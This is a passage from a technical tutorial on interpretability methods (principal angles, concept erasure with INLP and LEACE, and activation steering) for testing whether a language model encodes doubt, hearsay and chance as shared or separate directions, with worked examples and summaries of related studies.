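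The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles.

In the mixed case, suppose the doubt subspace contains every combination of $u$ and $v_{\text{doubt}}$, and the hearsay subspace every combination of $u$ and $v_{\text{hearsay}}$. Then

$$B_{\text{doubt}}^\top B_{\text{hearsay}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The principal angles between the two subspaces are 0° and 90°, and the overlap is 0.5. The category contrasts are 60° apart, which shows that they are related but not how. The principal angle of 0° shows that the subspaces share a direction.

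We can recover these subspaces only if the markers combine the directions in different proportions. If every doubt marker produced $u + v_{\text{doubt}}$, the data would contain a single line and the only principal angle would be 60°. To separate $u$ from $v_{\text{doubt}}$, we need another marker with a different ratio, such as $2u + v_{\text{doubt}}$. The strong, middling and weak versions of each claim may provide this variation.

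### Choosing the rank and a null distribution

The angles and overlap depend on the number of dimensions, or rank, of each subspace. Suppose the categories share only one direction, $u$, but the researcher gives each a subspace of rank 2. The extra dimension in each subspace will contain whatever else varies in that category's sentences. If these extra dimensions are unrelated, the angles are 0° and 90° and the overlap is 0.5, the same as in the mixed case.

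To avoid this, a researcher can find components in half of the claims and keep only those that also distinguish marked sentences from plain ones in the other half. The contrasts of four markers span at most four dimensions, which limits the number of components. Reporting every angle at several ranks is also better than reporting a single average.

Random subspaces of rank $k$ have an expected overlap of $k/d$, or about 0.0005 for rank 2 in 4,096 dimensions. Subspaces estimated from real activations easily exceed this, as single directions do. Subspaces built the same way from phrases without uncertainty give a better lower reference point, and two estimates of the same category's subspace give an upper one.

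A permutation test can show whether the categories matter. With six doubt markers and six hearsay markers, there are 462 ways to divide the twelve into two groups of six. If the true division produces a lower overlap than nearly all the others, doubt and hearsay differ more than we would expect from differences between individual markers. The test should keep all the sentences for each marker together, because shuffling individual sentences would put "reportedly" in both groups and make them artificially similar.

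### Overlap between kinds of refusal

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, used principal angles to analyze the ways chat models refuse requests. They studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main dataset had 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual content, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. Each request appeared once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and the researchers subtracted one last-token activation from the other.

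All five categories lead to the same choice between refusing and complying, so their subspaces could overlap just because they all encode that choice. To remove its effect, the researchers pooled the differences from all categories and found their principal components. They projected out the two components most correlated with how strongly the model favoured "REFUSE" over "COMPLY", then fitted a rank-2 subspace to the remaining differences in each category.

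They describe the overlap as high before this step and varied after it, but the averages show high overlap beforehand only for Llama. In the table, the two columns on removal give averages over the last 12 layers. The other columns give values for the eighth layer from the end, after removal.

| Model | Before removal | After removal | Range across pairs | Average across pairs | Same category, resampled data |
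|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.41–0.71 | 0.538 | 0.686 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.246 | 0.266 | 0.06–0.69 | 0.306 | 0.402 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.12–0.48 | 0.306 | 0.331 |

In Gemma and Mistral, the average overlap rose slightly after the largest components were removed. This can happen because smaller components then enter each rank-2 subspace, and those may overlap more.

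Given the last column, Mistral's low overlaps may largely reflect unstable estimates. Sharma and colleagues refitted each subspace on resampled training data, compared the results with random subspaces, and concluded that the subspaces were stable. But in Mistral, a category's subspace overlapped only slightly more with itself across resamples (0.331) than with other categories' subspaces (0.306).

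The related categories also differed between models. The overlap between deceptive requests and sexual content was 0.69 in Gemma, 0.41 in Llama and 0.12 in Mistral, so a result for doubt and hearsay in one model may not hold in another.

This method centres the differences by subtracting their average before finding the components. That is a problem for our question because the category contrast measures that average. In the worked model, centring would leave only noise, so the overlap would be close to that of random subspaces in the shared, mixed and separate cases. A study of doubt, hearsay and chance should therefore leave the average in, or report the angles between the averages separately.

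Overlap also only weakly predicted how removing one category's subspace affected other categories, because overlap is symmetric and the effects were often asymmetric.

### What to remove before comparing doubt, hearsay and chance

Implied probability is the closest equivalent of the refusal decision for doubt, hearsay and chance. In the earlier example where every marker lowered this probability by 20 points, the contrasts in the separate case became $r + \sqrt2\,v_c$, where $r$ is the "less likely" direction. The cosine between any two contrasts is 1/3 and falls to 0 once we project out $r$. If the prompt ends with a question such as "How certain is this?", the contrasts may also share a component for the answer the model is about to give. A researcher could find that component from the difference in log-probability between "certain" and "uncertain", much as Sharma and colleagues did for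 refusal.

Removing shared components can remove too much. In the mixed case, projecting out $u$ leaves the three contrasts at right angles, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the categories had nothing in common. The components most correlated with a model's answer about certainty could well include $u$. The safest approach is to report the angles before and after removal, and to explain that the angles after removal measure only what the categories share beyond implied probability or the expected answer.

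### U-Space and axes made orthogonal by construction

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to mapping several kinds of uncertainty. It describes four: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. It aims to detect when a model's own answer is likely to be wrong, and it has no category for hearsay or chance.

The researchers built the directions from individual words instead of sentences. They took 61 words that signal uncertainty and 348 that signal certainty from published lists, and used a separate language model to sort them into the four categories. They then used the J-lens, which estimates how a small change in an intermediate activation affects the model's later output, to find a direction in the residual stream for each word. For each category, they averaged the directions of the uncertainty words and subtracted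 the average for the certainty words.

They then put the four resulting unit vectors into a matrix $B$ and computed

$$U = B\,(B^\top B)^{-1/2}$$

The columns of $U$ are always at right angles, because

$$U^\top U = (B^\top B)^{-1/2}\,B^\top B\,(B^\top B)^{-1/2} = I$$

The formula produces right angles from any linearly independent starting vectors, even if they have cosines of 0.99. The right angles between the U-Space axes are therefore no evidence that the model represents the four kinds of uncertainty separately. In the mixed case, the formula would turn each of the three contrasts by about 19.5° and leave them at right angles to each other, even though half of each contrast's squared length was shared beforehand.

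The matrix $B^\top B$ contains the cosines before this step and would be more informative. Braun and colleagues do report cosines from a related experiment. For each category, they wrote 12 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in a pair differed only in whether the problem was present. In one ambiguity pair, a question about two delivery vans says either "It was loaded" or "The morning van was loaded". The mean differences for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence had pairwise cosines of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

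These values suggest that the directions are partly shared and partly distinct. The vocabulary closest to each direction also differed, and included "ambiguous" for ambiguity, "inability" for incompleteness and "controversial" for conflicting evidence. With only 12 pairs per category, noise may have made the cosines too small. But many of the altered questions have no definite answer, which could make the directions similar for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty itself.

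To predict errors, the researchers measured how strongly the activation at the end of the model's reasoning aligned with the four axes. They multiplied this alignment by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions to get a score. They tested the score on three reasoning models and four sets of questions, comparing only answers of similar length because wrong answers tend to be longer. The AUROCs were 0.684 for Gemma 4, 0.710 for Qwen3.5 and 0.683 for Magistral, compared with 0.662, 0.691 and 0.636 for the best competing method on each. Alignment alone had AUROCs between 0.663 and 0.676. The score also predicted errors when the reasoning contained none of the uncertainty words, so it does more than detect those words.

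The researchers also added single axes to Qwen3.5's activations. They show sample continuations in which the model hesitates over simple questions, but don't report how often this happened. Neither experiment tests whether the categories are separate, because the error score combines all four axes and the hesitation could come from a component that the axes share.

Making axes orthogonal also changes what they represent. In the mixed case, with the contrasts scaled to length 1, the new doubt axis is

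$$1.18\,\hat d_{\text{doubt}} - 0.24\,\hat d_{\text{hearsay}} - 0.24\,\hat d_{\text{chance}}$$

Adding this axis to an activation increases doubt and subtracts some hearsay and chance. If the model's output then showed more doubt but no more hearsay, the subtraction could be why hearsay didn't increase.

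## Erasing one category and retesting the others

Concept erasure edits the activations so that no linear probe can recover the doubt label, and then measures how well probes detect hearsay and chance in the edited activations. If doubt and hearsay share a direction, erasing doubt should also remove hearsay, but if they have separate directions, a hearsay probe should work as well as before.

### Projecting out the doubt contrast

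The simplest edit removes each activation's position along the doubt contrast. If $\hat d$ is the contrast divided by its length, the edited activation is

$$h' = h - (\hat d \cdot h)\,\hat d$$

Doubt sentences and plain assertions then have the same mean, and in the worked model the AUROC for doubt falls to 0.5. The hearsay contrast in the mixed case becomes

$$(1,0,1,0) - \tfrac12(1,1,0,0) = (\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 1, 0)$$

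Its length falls from 1.41 to 1.22, and a hearsay probe retrained on the edited activations scores $\Phi(1.73) \approx 0.958$. In general, a contrast at an angle $\theta_{AB}$ to the erased one keeps a fraction $\sin\theta_{AB}$ of its length:

$$\text{AUROC}_{B \text{ after erasing } A} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert d_B\rVert \sin\theta_{AB}}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

| Probe | Shared | Mixed | Separate |
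|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, before erasing doubt | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Hearsay, after erasing doubt | 0.5 | 0.958 | 0.977 |
| Trained on hearsay, tested on chance, before erasing doubt | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.5 |
| Trained on hearsay, tested on chance, after erasing doubt | 0.5 | 0.718 | 0.5 |

The hearsay score barely moves in the mixed case, although half of each contrast's squared length lies along $u$. Erasing doubt removes a combination of $u$ and $v_{\text{doubt}}$, which accounts for only a quarter of the hearsay contrast's squared length. The score would fall to 0.75 only if the two contrasts were within about 20° of each other. If a hearsay probe still works after doubt is erased, that is therefore evidence against a single shared direction, but it doesn't show that the categories are separate.

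Transfer between the two remaining categories is a more sensitive measure. In the mixed case, erasing doubt lowers transfer between hearsay and chance from 0.841 to 0.718, because part of what they share is also part of doubt. If hearsay and chance shared a direction that doubt lacked, their transfer would stay at 0.841.

Doubt may also occupy more than one direction. If doubt markers combine $u$ and $v_{\text{doubt}}$ in different proportions, a researcher can find and erase both directions. In the mixed case, transfer from hearsay to chance then falls to 0.5, but a hearsay probe still scores 0.921 on hearsay because $v_{\text{hearsay}}$ remains.

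### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced a method that removes directions one at a time, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Applied to doubt, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to separate doubt sentences from plain assertions.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, which removes all variation along its weights.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and project again.
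4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing. The product of all the projections is the eraser.

The repetition is needed because a classifier's weights do not always point along the contrast. In the earlier mixed case with extra noise along $u$, projecting out the logistic probe's direction removes almost none of $u$, and a second probe still detects doubt with an AUROC of 0.63.

But INLP can remove far more than the concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) tried to erase information about parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method removed 17 dimensions. Erasure disrupted BERT's predictions most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with their method.

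A single well-chosen projection can be enough to hide a category from linear classifiers. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared one projection along the difference of means with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word representations. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, but INLP did better on one measure of bias.

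### Linear guardedness and LEACE

Activations linearly guard a label if no linear predictor of the label can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which ignores the activation. The condition must hold for every convex loss function, including the one used to train logistic probes. Belrose and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a much simpler one:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{doubt}] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{plain}]$$

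One half of the proof is that a probe can't beat a constant if both classes have the same mean. With a convex loss, the probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. Its output is the same at both means, so a constant equal to that output does at least as well.

Many edits make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance, among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift:

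$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, $W$ is a whitening matrix, $W^+$ reverses the whitening, and $P$ projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the label. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten the activation, so that the data have equal variance in every direction.
2. Keep only the part that lies in directions correlated with the label.
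3. Reverse the whitening and subtract the result from the original activation.

With two labels, such as doubt and plain, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{+}(x-\mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{+} d}\; d$$

where $d$ is the doubt contrast, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\Sigma^+$ is its pseudoinverse. LEACE thus subtracts a multiple of the contrast, as the simple projection does, but chooses the multiple with a score that takes correlated noise into account. In the worked model the two edits differ only by a constant shift, which doesn't affect any AUROC.

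### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds for the distribution used to fit the eraser, but errors in the estimated contrast can leave doubt detectable in new sentences. As before, the worked model has 4,096 noisy dimensions, and the researcher estimates the doubt contrast from 320 marked sentences and 320 plain ones. Projecting out this estimate removes about 24% of the true contrast's squared length, and an ideal probe would still detect doubt in new sentences with an AUROC of 0.960. If doubt and hearsay shared a single direction, the probe would detect hearsay equally well, so the result would look like a mixture.

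Before interpreting any result for hearsay, the researcher has to confirm that the eraser removes doubt from the model's activations on new sentences. This requires three sets of claims: one to fit the eraser, one to retrain the probes and one to test them.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, shows how much the effect of removing directions can depend on whether they are fitted and tested on separate data. Liu trained a classifier to tell apart three kinds of failure in a Llama model's answers to medical questions. When Liu fitted three directions and tested their removal on the same data, the classifier's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 25.8%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. With separate data, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points.

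The score below 33.3% is a warning sign. If an eraser makes the class means equal across a whole dataset, any difference between them in one part must be offset by an opposite difference in the rest. A probe trained on the first part will then tend to rank the classes backwards in the rest.

The guarantee also covers only linear predictors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase face attributes from the outputs of four image models. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new images. A small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

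Even the last step of a language model can be enough to recover an erased label. That step uses a softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities for many possible tokens. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. If opposite quadrants have the same label, no linear probe can predict the label, but a softmax classifier with four classes can identify the quadrant and therefore the label.

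Stronger erasure can remove other information along with the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that a function that outputs random vectors hides a concept perfectly but destroys everything else. Linear erasure is appropriate for testing whether the categories share a linear direction, but the model may still be able to use doubt afterwards. Later layers are nonlinear, and if the researcher edits only the full stop, these layers can also copy the information again from "I think" earlier in the sentence.

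### Frozen and retrained probes

The scores in the table come from probes retrained after the edit. A researcher could also freeze the original hearsay probe and apply it to the edited activations. In the worked model both methods give the same result. Projecting an activation before applying a probe is equivalent to projecting the probe's weights. The original hearsay probe points along the hearsay contrast, so its projected weights point along what remains of that contrast, as a retrained probe's would.

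Correlated noise breaks this agreement. In the separate case, each sentence's topic might add the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 2, to the positions along $u$, $v_{\text{doubt}}$ and $v_{\text{hearsay}}$. A logistic probe for hearsay then learns to cancel the topic by subtracting the positions along $u$ and $v_{\text{doubt}}$, and scores 0.950. After the researcher projects out $v_{\text{doubt}}$, the frozen probe no longer subtracts enough of the topic's effect, and its score falls to 0.804. A retrained probe gives more weight to $u$ and reaches 0.924.

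From the frozen score alone, hearsay would seem to depend on doubt, although the two contrasts are at right angles. LEACE avoids this problem in this example by replacing the position along $v_{\text{doubt}}$ with the best linear prediction from the other positions, so the frozen probe can still cancel the topic and also scores 0.924. The small drop from 0.950 remains even with retraining, because the doubt direction contained useful information about the topic. A slight fall in the hearsay score is therefore weak evidence that hearsay and doubt overlap.

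Both scores are worth reporting. The retrained score shows whether any linear information about hearsay remains, while the frozen score shows whether an existing hearsay detector depended on what the eraser removed. The frozen detector may be closer to the model's later layers, whose weights do not adapt to the edit either.

### Two erasure experiments on truth

Ying and colleagues used erasure to look for both general and specific truth directions. Their method, Stratified INLP, begins with a probe trained on all domains together. They projected out its direction, trained another joint probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction alone classified statements with accuracy ranging from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a test in which models lie about insider trading. Later directions also worked across domains.

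Ying and colleagues then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and after that ran INLP on each domain separately. The directions from this last step were accurate in their own domain but mostly scored near 0.5 in the others. They acknowledge that INLP is not ideal for erasure, but chose it because it produces several directions at right angles to one another.

These results fit a mixture, but the procedure can create some of this pattern. Even in the worked model's separate case, the joint probe detects all three categories, so Stratified INLP would classify its direction as general. Projecting that direction out also pushes the three contrasts apart, because what remains of them must sum to zero. Each pair then has a cosine of −0.5, and a doubt probe scores 0.207 on hearsay. With ten domains, the cosine would be only −1/9, so transfer scores would be close to 0.5.

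In the other experiment, which used no joint probes, Ying and colleagues erased one truth type at a time with LEACE, then retrained the probes and repeated the transfer tests. The AUROC for the erased type fell to about 0.5. Probes for the other types still worked almost perfectly on their own type, but they no longer transferred to some types they had worked on before. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased type and the training type.

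In the worked model's mixed case, erasing doubt similarly hardly affects the hearsay probe on hearsay but weakens its transfer to chance. The failures for truth were more severe, which suggests that the erased directions contained most of what some types shared.

Ying and colleagues estimate the size of each shared subspace from these results by assuming that erasing a type removes every direction it shares with others. This assumption is too strong when LEACE removes a single direction. In the mixed case, part of $u$ survives the erasure of doubt, so transfer falls to 0.718 instead of 0.5. Their estimated sizes are therefore approximate.

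### Adapting Stratified INLP to three categories

For doubt, hearsay and chance, each removal should depend on a transfer test, so that the procedure does not treat a sum of unrelated directions as a common one:

1. Train a probe on each pair of categories and test it on the third. If all three scores are above 0.5, train a joint probe on all the categories and project out its direction. Repeat until at least one score is no longer above 0.5.
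2. Test transfer within each pair in what remains. If it works both ways, train a joint probe on that pair and project out its direction, starting with the pair that transfers best.
3. Train a probe on each category separately, and test it on all three.

"Above 0.5" means above nearly all the scores from shuffled labels. In the worked model, the probes in the last step have these scores on their own categories:

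| Case | What the procedure removes | Doubt | Hearsay | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | One direction for all three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed | One direction for all three | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| Doubt and chance paired | One direction for that pair | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| Separate | Nothing | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

The scores in the mixed case understate how much is specific to each category, because the joint direction, $(3,1,1,1)/\sqrt{12}$, includes a little of each specific direction, and projecting it out also removes part of each one. A probe that used $v_{\text{doubt}}$ alone would score 0.921.

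### Controls

A fall in the hearsay score means little unless erasing other directions of the same rank (number of dimensions) leaves it unchanged. The usual comparison is with random directions. Liu used ten of them in a test of "overthinking", in which the model usually answers a question correctly but gets it wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Erasing the overthinking direction by projection lowered accuracy on 1,273 medical questions by 3.6 percentage points. Erasing the random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

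This shows that the model uses the direction, but not that the direction is specific to overthinking. In Liu's data, 88% of the overthinking contrast lay along a direction shared by all kinds of wrong answer, so erasing a direction for errors in general would have been a more informative comparison. The result also depends on the erasure method. Liu attributes it to LEACE in the abstract but explains in a footnote that the method was a projection along the difference of means. A version with whitening lowered accuracy by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points, and Liu did not test full LEACE.

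Random directions are also an easy control to pass, because in 4,096 dimensions erasing one removes on average only 1/4096 of a contrast's squared length. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a stricter control that matches random erasures to the real one in energy as well. It also erased three concepts from BERT (negation, sentiment and entailment) and ran five tasks to check whether each erasure affected the right abilities. Eight of the 11 checks succeeded.

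As controls for the uncertainty test, a researcher can erase the padding contrast, a contrast between two topics, and negation. If erasing the padding contrast lowers the hearsay score as much as erasing doubt does, sentence length explains the drop better than a shared uncertainty direction.

Another check is whether the model can still predict ordinary text after the edit. Belrose and colleagues tested this by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Random erasure left the loss at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between dimensions raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 achieved by predicting tokens from their overall frequency alone. With that method, the researchers would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. Erasing doubt from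 one layer should raise the loss far less, and a large rise would suggest that the eraser had removed much more than doubt.

### Erasing the wrong thing

An eraser removes whatever differs on average between the two groups it receives. In their main example, He and colleagues tried to erase whether a chest X-ray showed a drainage tube. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so most images with a tube also showed that condition. The eraser, LEACE, was meant to preserve information about the collapsed lung, but it lowered a linear probe's AUROC for that condition from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

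He and colleagues call this remaining information conditional leakage. They prove that when two labels are correlated, no eraser can make one linearly undetectable both overall and within each group while preserving linear information about the other. Their alternative removes only the differences within each diagnosis. It left the tube about equally detectable among patients with the same diagnosis (0.767) but kept the AUROC for the collapsed lung at 0.865.

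The same problem can arise if a researcher pools equal numbers of plain, doubt, hearsay and chance sentences and erases "doubt versus everything else". In the mixed case, the erased direction is the doubt contrast minus the average of the other groups:

$$(1,1,0,0) - \tfrac13\big[(0,0,0,0) + (1,0,1,0) + (1,0,0,1)\big] = (\tfrac13, 1, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$$

When the categories share one direction, the erased direction is at right angles to the hearsay contrast, so the AUROC for hearsay stays at 0.977. A probe can also still separate doubt from plain assertions, with an AUROC of 0.876, because the edit only makes doubt match the average of the other groups. When the categories have separate directions, the AUROC for hearsay falls slightly, to 0.972, so the test would put the two cases in the wrong order.

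To prevent this, the researcher should fit the doubt eraser only to doubt sentences and plain assertions, matching the two groups on claims, tenses, contexts and implied probability. In the earlier example of separate directions plus a common "less likely" direction, erasing doubt reduces transfer from hearsay to chance from 0.793 to 0.718, which is also the final score in a true mixture.

If the researcher cannot match the ratings, they can erase the implied probability first, since LEACE also accepts numerical labels. Its guarantee then applies to least-squares predictions of the rating. As with the regression on ratings, the ratings have to vary within each category, or erasing the rating will also erase doubt.

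## Steering with one category and watching the others

Transfer tests, angles and probes retrained after erasure describe what the activations contain, but later layers could ignore a direction even if a probe can read doubt from it perfectly. Steering can test whether the model uses a direction by changing the activations while the model runs and observing the output. If adding the doubt contrast to the activations for a plain assertion makes the model treat the speaker as unsure, later layers respond to something in that contrast. If it also makes the model attribute the claim to somebody else, the effects of doubt and hearsay overlap.

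### The effect matrix

The edit is a single addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat d_c$$

Here $\hat d_c$ is the contrast for category $c$, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the dose. The researcher applies it to held-out plain assertions, such as "The Velmar bridge will be closed on Friday", and then asks the model one of three questions:

- Is the speaker unsure whether the bridge will be closed?
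- Did the speaker learn about the closure from someone else?
- Does the closure depend on chance?

The outcome for question $k$ is the log-odds of "yes", and the effect of steering is its average change across claims:

$$L_k = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}, \qquad E_{ck} = \text{mean}\big[L_k(\text{steered with } c) - L_k(\text{not steered})\big]$$

The nine values form an effect matrix, with a row for each steering category and a column for each question. The diagonal cells show whether steering with a category affects the outcome for its own question, and the other six cells show whether it affects the other outcomes. If a diagonal cell is near zero, the intervention may have failed, so we can learn little from the rest of that row.

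The answers to some questions shift more easily than others, so raw effects in different columns are not comparable. The researcher can correct for this by asking the same questions about sentences that contain the markers, then dividing each steering effect by the effect of the real marker. Suppose real doubt markers raise the log-odds on the first question by 2, and real hearsay markers raise them on the second by 5. A doubt vector that raises both by 1 then has half the effect of a real doubt marker and a fifth of the effect of a real hearsay marker.

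The marked sentences also show how much overlap to expect. If adding "I think" to a sentence makes the model more likely to answer that the closure depends on chance, steering with doubt should have the same effect. That overlap would reflect how the model processes English rather than a side effect of steering.

The edit should cover the tokens of the sentence but not those of the question or answer. Steering the answer tokens too could make the model's own tone hesitant about everything without changing how it interprets the speaker. Editing only the full stop may have too little effect, because later tokens can still attend to the unedited words of the claim.

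Yes/no questions may also suggest an interpretation that the model wouldn't otherwise give. A second version of the test can use an open question instead, such as "Why might the bridge not be closed on Friday?" Judges who don't know which vector was added can then record whether the answer mentions the speaker's doubt, another source or chance.

### The same angles can give different effects

Later layers turn the activation into behaviour. In the worked model, we can represent this step with a unit vector $r_k$ for each outcome, called a readout. Adding a whole contrast $d_c$ changes outcome $k$ by $r_k \cdot d_c$. The effect therefore depends on the angle between the contrast and the readout, and we can't work out that angle from the angles between contrasts.

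In the mixed case, the doubt contrast is $(1,1,0,0)$. If each category's readout points along its own contrast, the hearsay readout is $(1,0,1,0)/\sqrt2$, and adding the doubt contrast moves the doubt outcome by 1.41 and the hearsay outcome by 0.71. If later layers use only $u$ for all three outcomes, the same addition moves every outcome by 1. If they ignore $u$ and use only the specific directions, it moves only the doubt outcome.

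| Case | Readout for each outcome | Doubt outcome | Hearsay outcome | Chance outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | $u$ for all three | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Mixed | The category's own contrast | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mixed | $u$ for all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | The category's specific direction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate | The category's specific direction | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate | The sum of the specific directions, for all three | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

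The table gives the effects of adding the doubt contrast. The last row is the hardest case for finding a shared direction by steering. In that case, the categories have nothing in common at the layer we steer, but later layers combine them into one general response, so steering with any of them has the same effects. Equal effects therefore do not show that the contrasts share a direction.

Unequal effects are more informative because rows of the matrix that differ reliably rule out a single direction. If all three categories share one direction, steering with any of them at the same dose adds the same vector, so the three rows must be identical whatever the readouts are. Noise in the contrasts also makes rows differ a little, so the researcher should compare the differences with those produced by steering with two doubt contrasts estimated from separate halves of the claims.

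When the rows are identical, a further experiment can distinguish the mixed case from the separate one. The researcher subtracts from the doubt contrast its projection onto the plane spanned by the hearsay and chance contrasts, then steers with the remainder. In the separate case this projection is zero, so the effect stays at 0.82. In the mixed case the remainder is $(\tfrac13, 1, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$, and if later layers read only $u$, the effect falls from 1 to 0.33.

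Readouts can also make the matrix asymmetric. Suppose that, in the mixed case, the doubt outcome depends only on $u$ and the hearsay outcome depends only on $v_{\text{hearsay}}$. Adding the hearsay contrast then moves the doubt outcome by 1, but adding the doubt contrast doesn't move the hearsay outcome, even though the angle between the contrasts is 60° in both tests.

Sharma and colleagues found both patterns when they intervened on categories of refusal. They removed one category's subspace by projection, which is closer to erasure than to steering, and measured how the difference between the log-probabilities of "REFUSE" and "COMPLY" changed for requests in every category. The table gives the average size of the change over the last 12 layers.

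| Model | Same category | Other categories | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Steering with one category affected the other categories 91% to 96% as much as it affected that category itself, although the categories' subspaces had an average overlap of only 0.27 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral, excluding the components linked to the decision. We would expect this because all the categories feed into one readout: every column measures the same choice between refusing and complying. A study of doubt, hearsay and chance could get the same result if it used a single "hedging" score for all three.

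Some pairs of categories also affected each other unequally, which the averages don't show. At the eighth layer from the end in Gemma, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected the refusal of harmful and sexual requests, but the reverse had little effect. Sharma and colleagues relate this to the angle between each category's subspace and the subspace most correlated with the decision. Categories whose subspaces were closer to the decision subspace tended to have larger effects on the others. The correlation between overlap and effect size was only about 0.35 in a 70B Llama model and 0.21 in a 27B Gemma model, and a 24B Mistral model showed a different trend.

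### Which direction to add

The researcher could steer with either the category contrast or the weights of a trained probe. These directions may differ greatly. In the mixed case with extra noise along $u$, for example, the logistic probe for doubt relies almost entirely on $v_{\text{doubt}}$. If later layers read only $u$, a step of length 1 along the contrast moves the outcome by 0.71, but an equal step along the probe moves it by only 0.06, even though the probe detects doubt better.

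Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a series of directions that runs from a probe to the difference of means:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class means, $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, and $\lambda$ controls how much the covariance affects the probe. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that puts less weight on noisy directions, and a very large one gives the plain difference of means.

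For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes in the series had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The directions that steered best were much closer to the difference of means. With truthfulness, a direction near the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did when both had the same side effect on other text. With sentiment, the best probe initially steered about as well as the difference of means. But when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, the direction with $\lambda$ equal to the average within-class variance per dimension steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the difference of means, compared with 76% to 100% before.

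They also predicted the steering effects with arithmetic much like that of the worked model, by assuming that only the component of a push along $\Delta\mu$ affects behaviour:

$$\frac{S(\lambda)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu)$$

$S$ is the steering effect and $a$ is the dose that produces the chosen side effect. Across 14 directions, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was at least 0.91 for every model and concept. The predicted sizes were less accurate. For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction near the best probe had a predicted effect of 0.33 but a measured effect of 0.64, so other components of the push must also have contributed.

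The category contrast is therefore the better default for the effect matrix. With probe weights, steering with doubt could show no effect on hearsay simply because the doubt probe's weights had little or no component along $u$.

### Matching the doses

To compare rows, the researcher needs equal doses, and "equal" can be defined in several ways. The simplest is to set $\alpha$ to a fixed share of the activation's typical length. Liu, for example, used steps of about 17% when trying to correct a model's medical answers. But a step of the same relative length can disrupt one model far more than another. Sadeghi and Becker found that a 10% step in Gemma had a side effect about 100 times the size they were aiming for, so they used 1% for that model.

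They defined the side effect by how much steering changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

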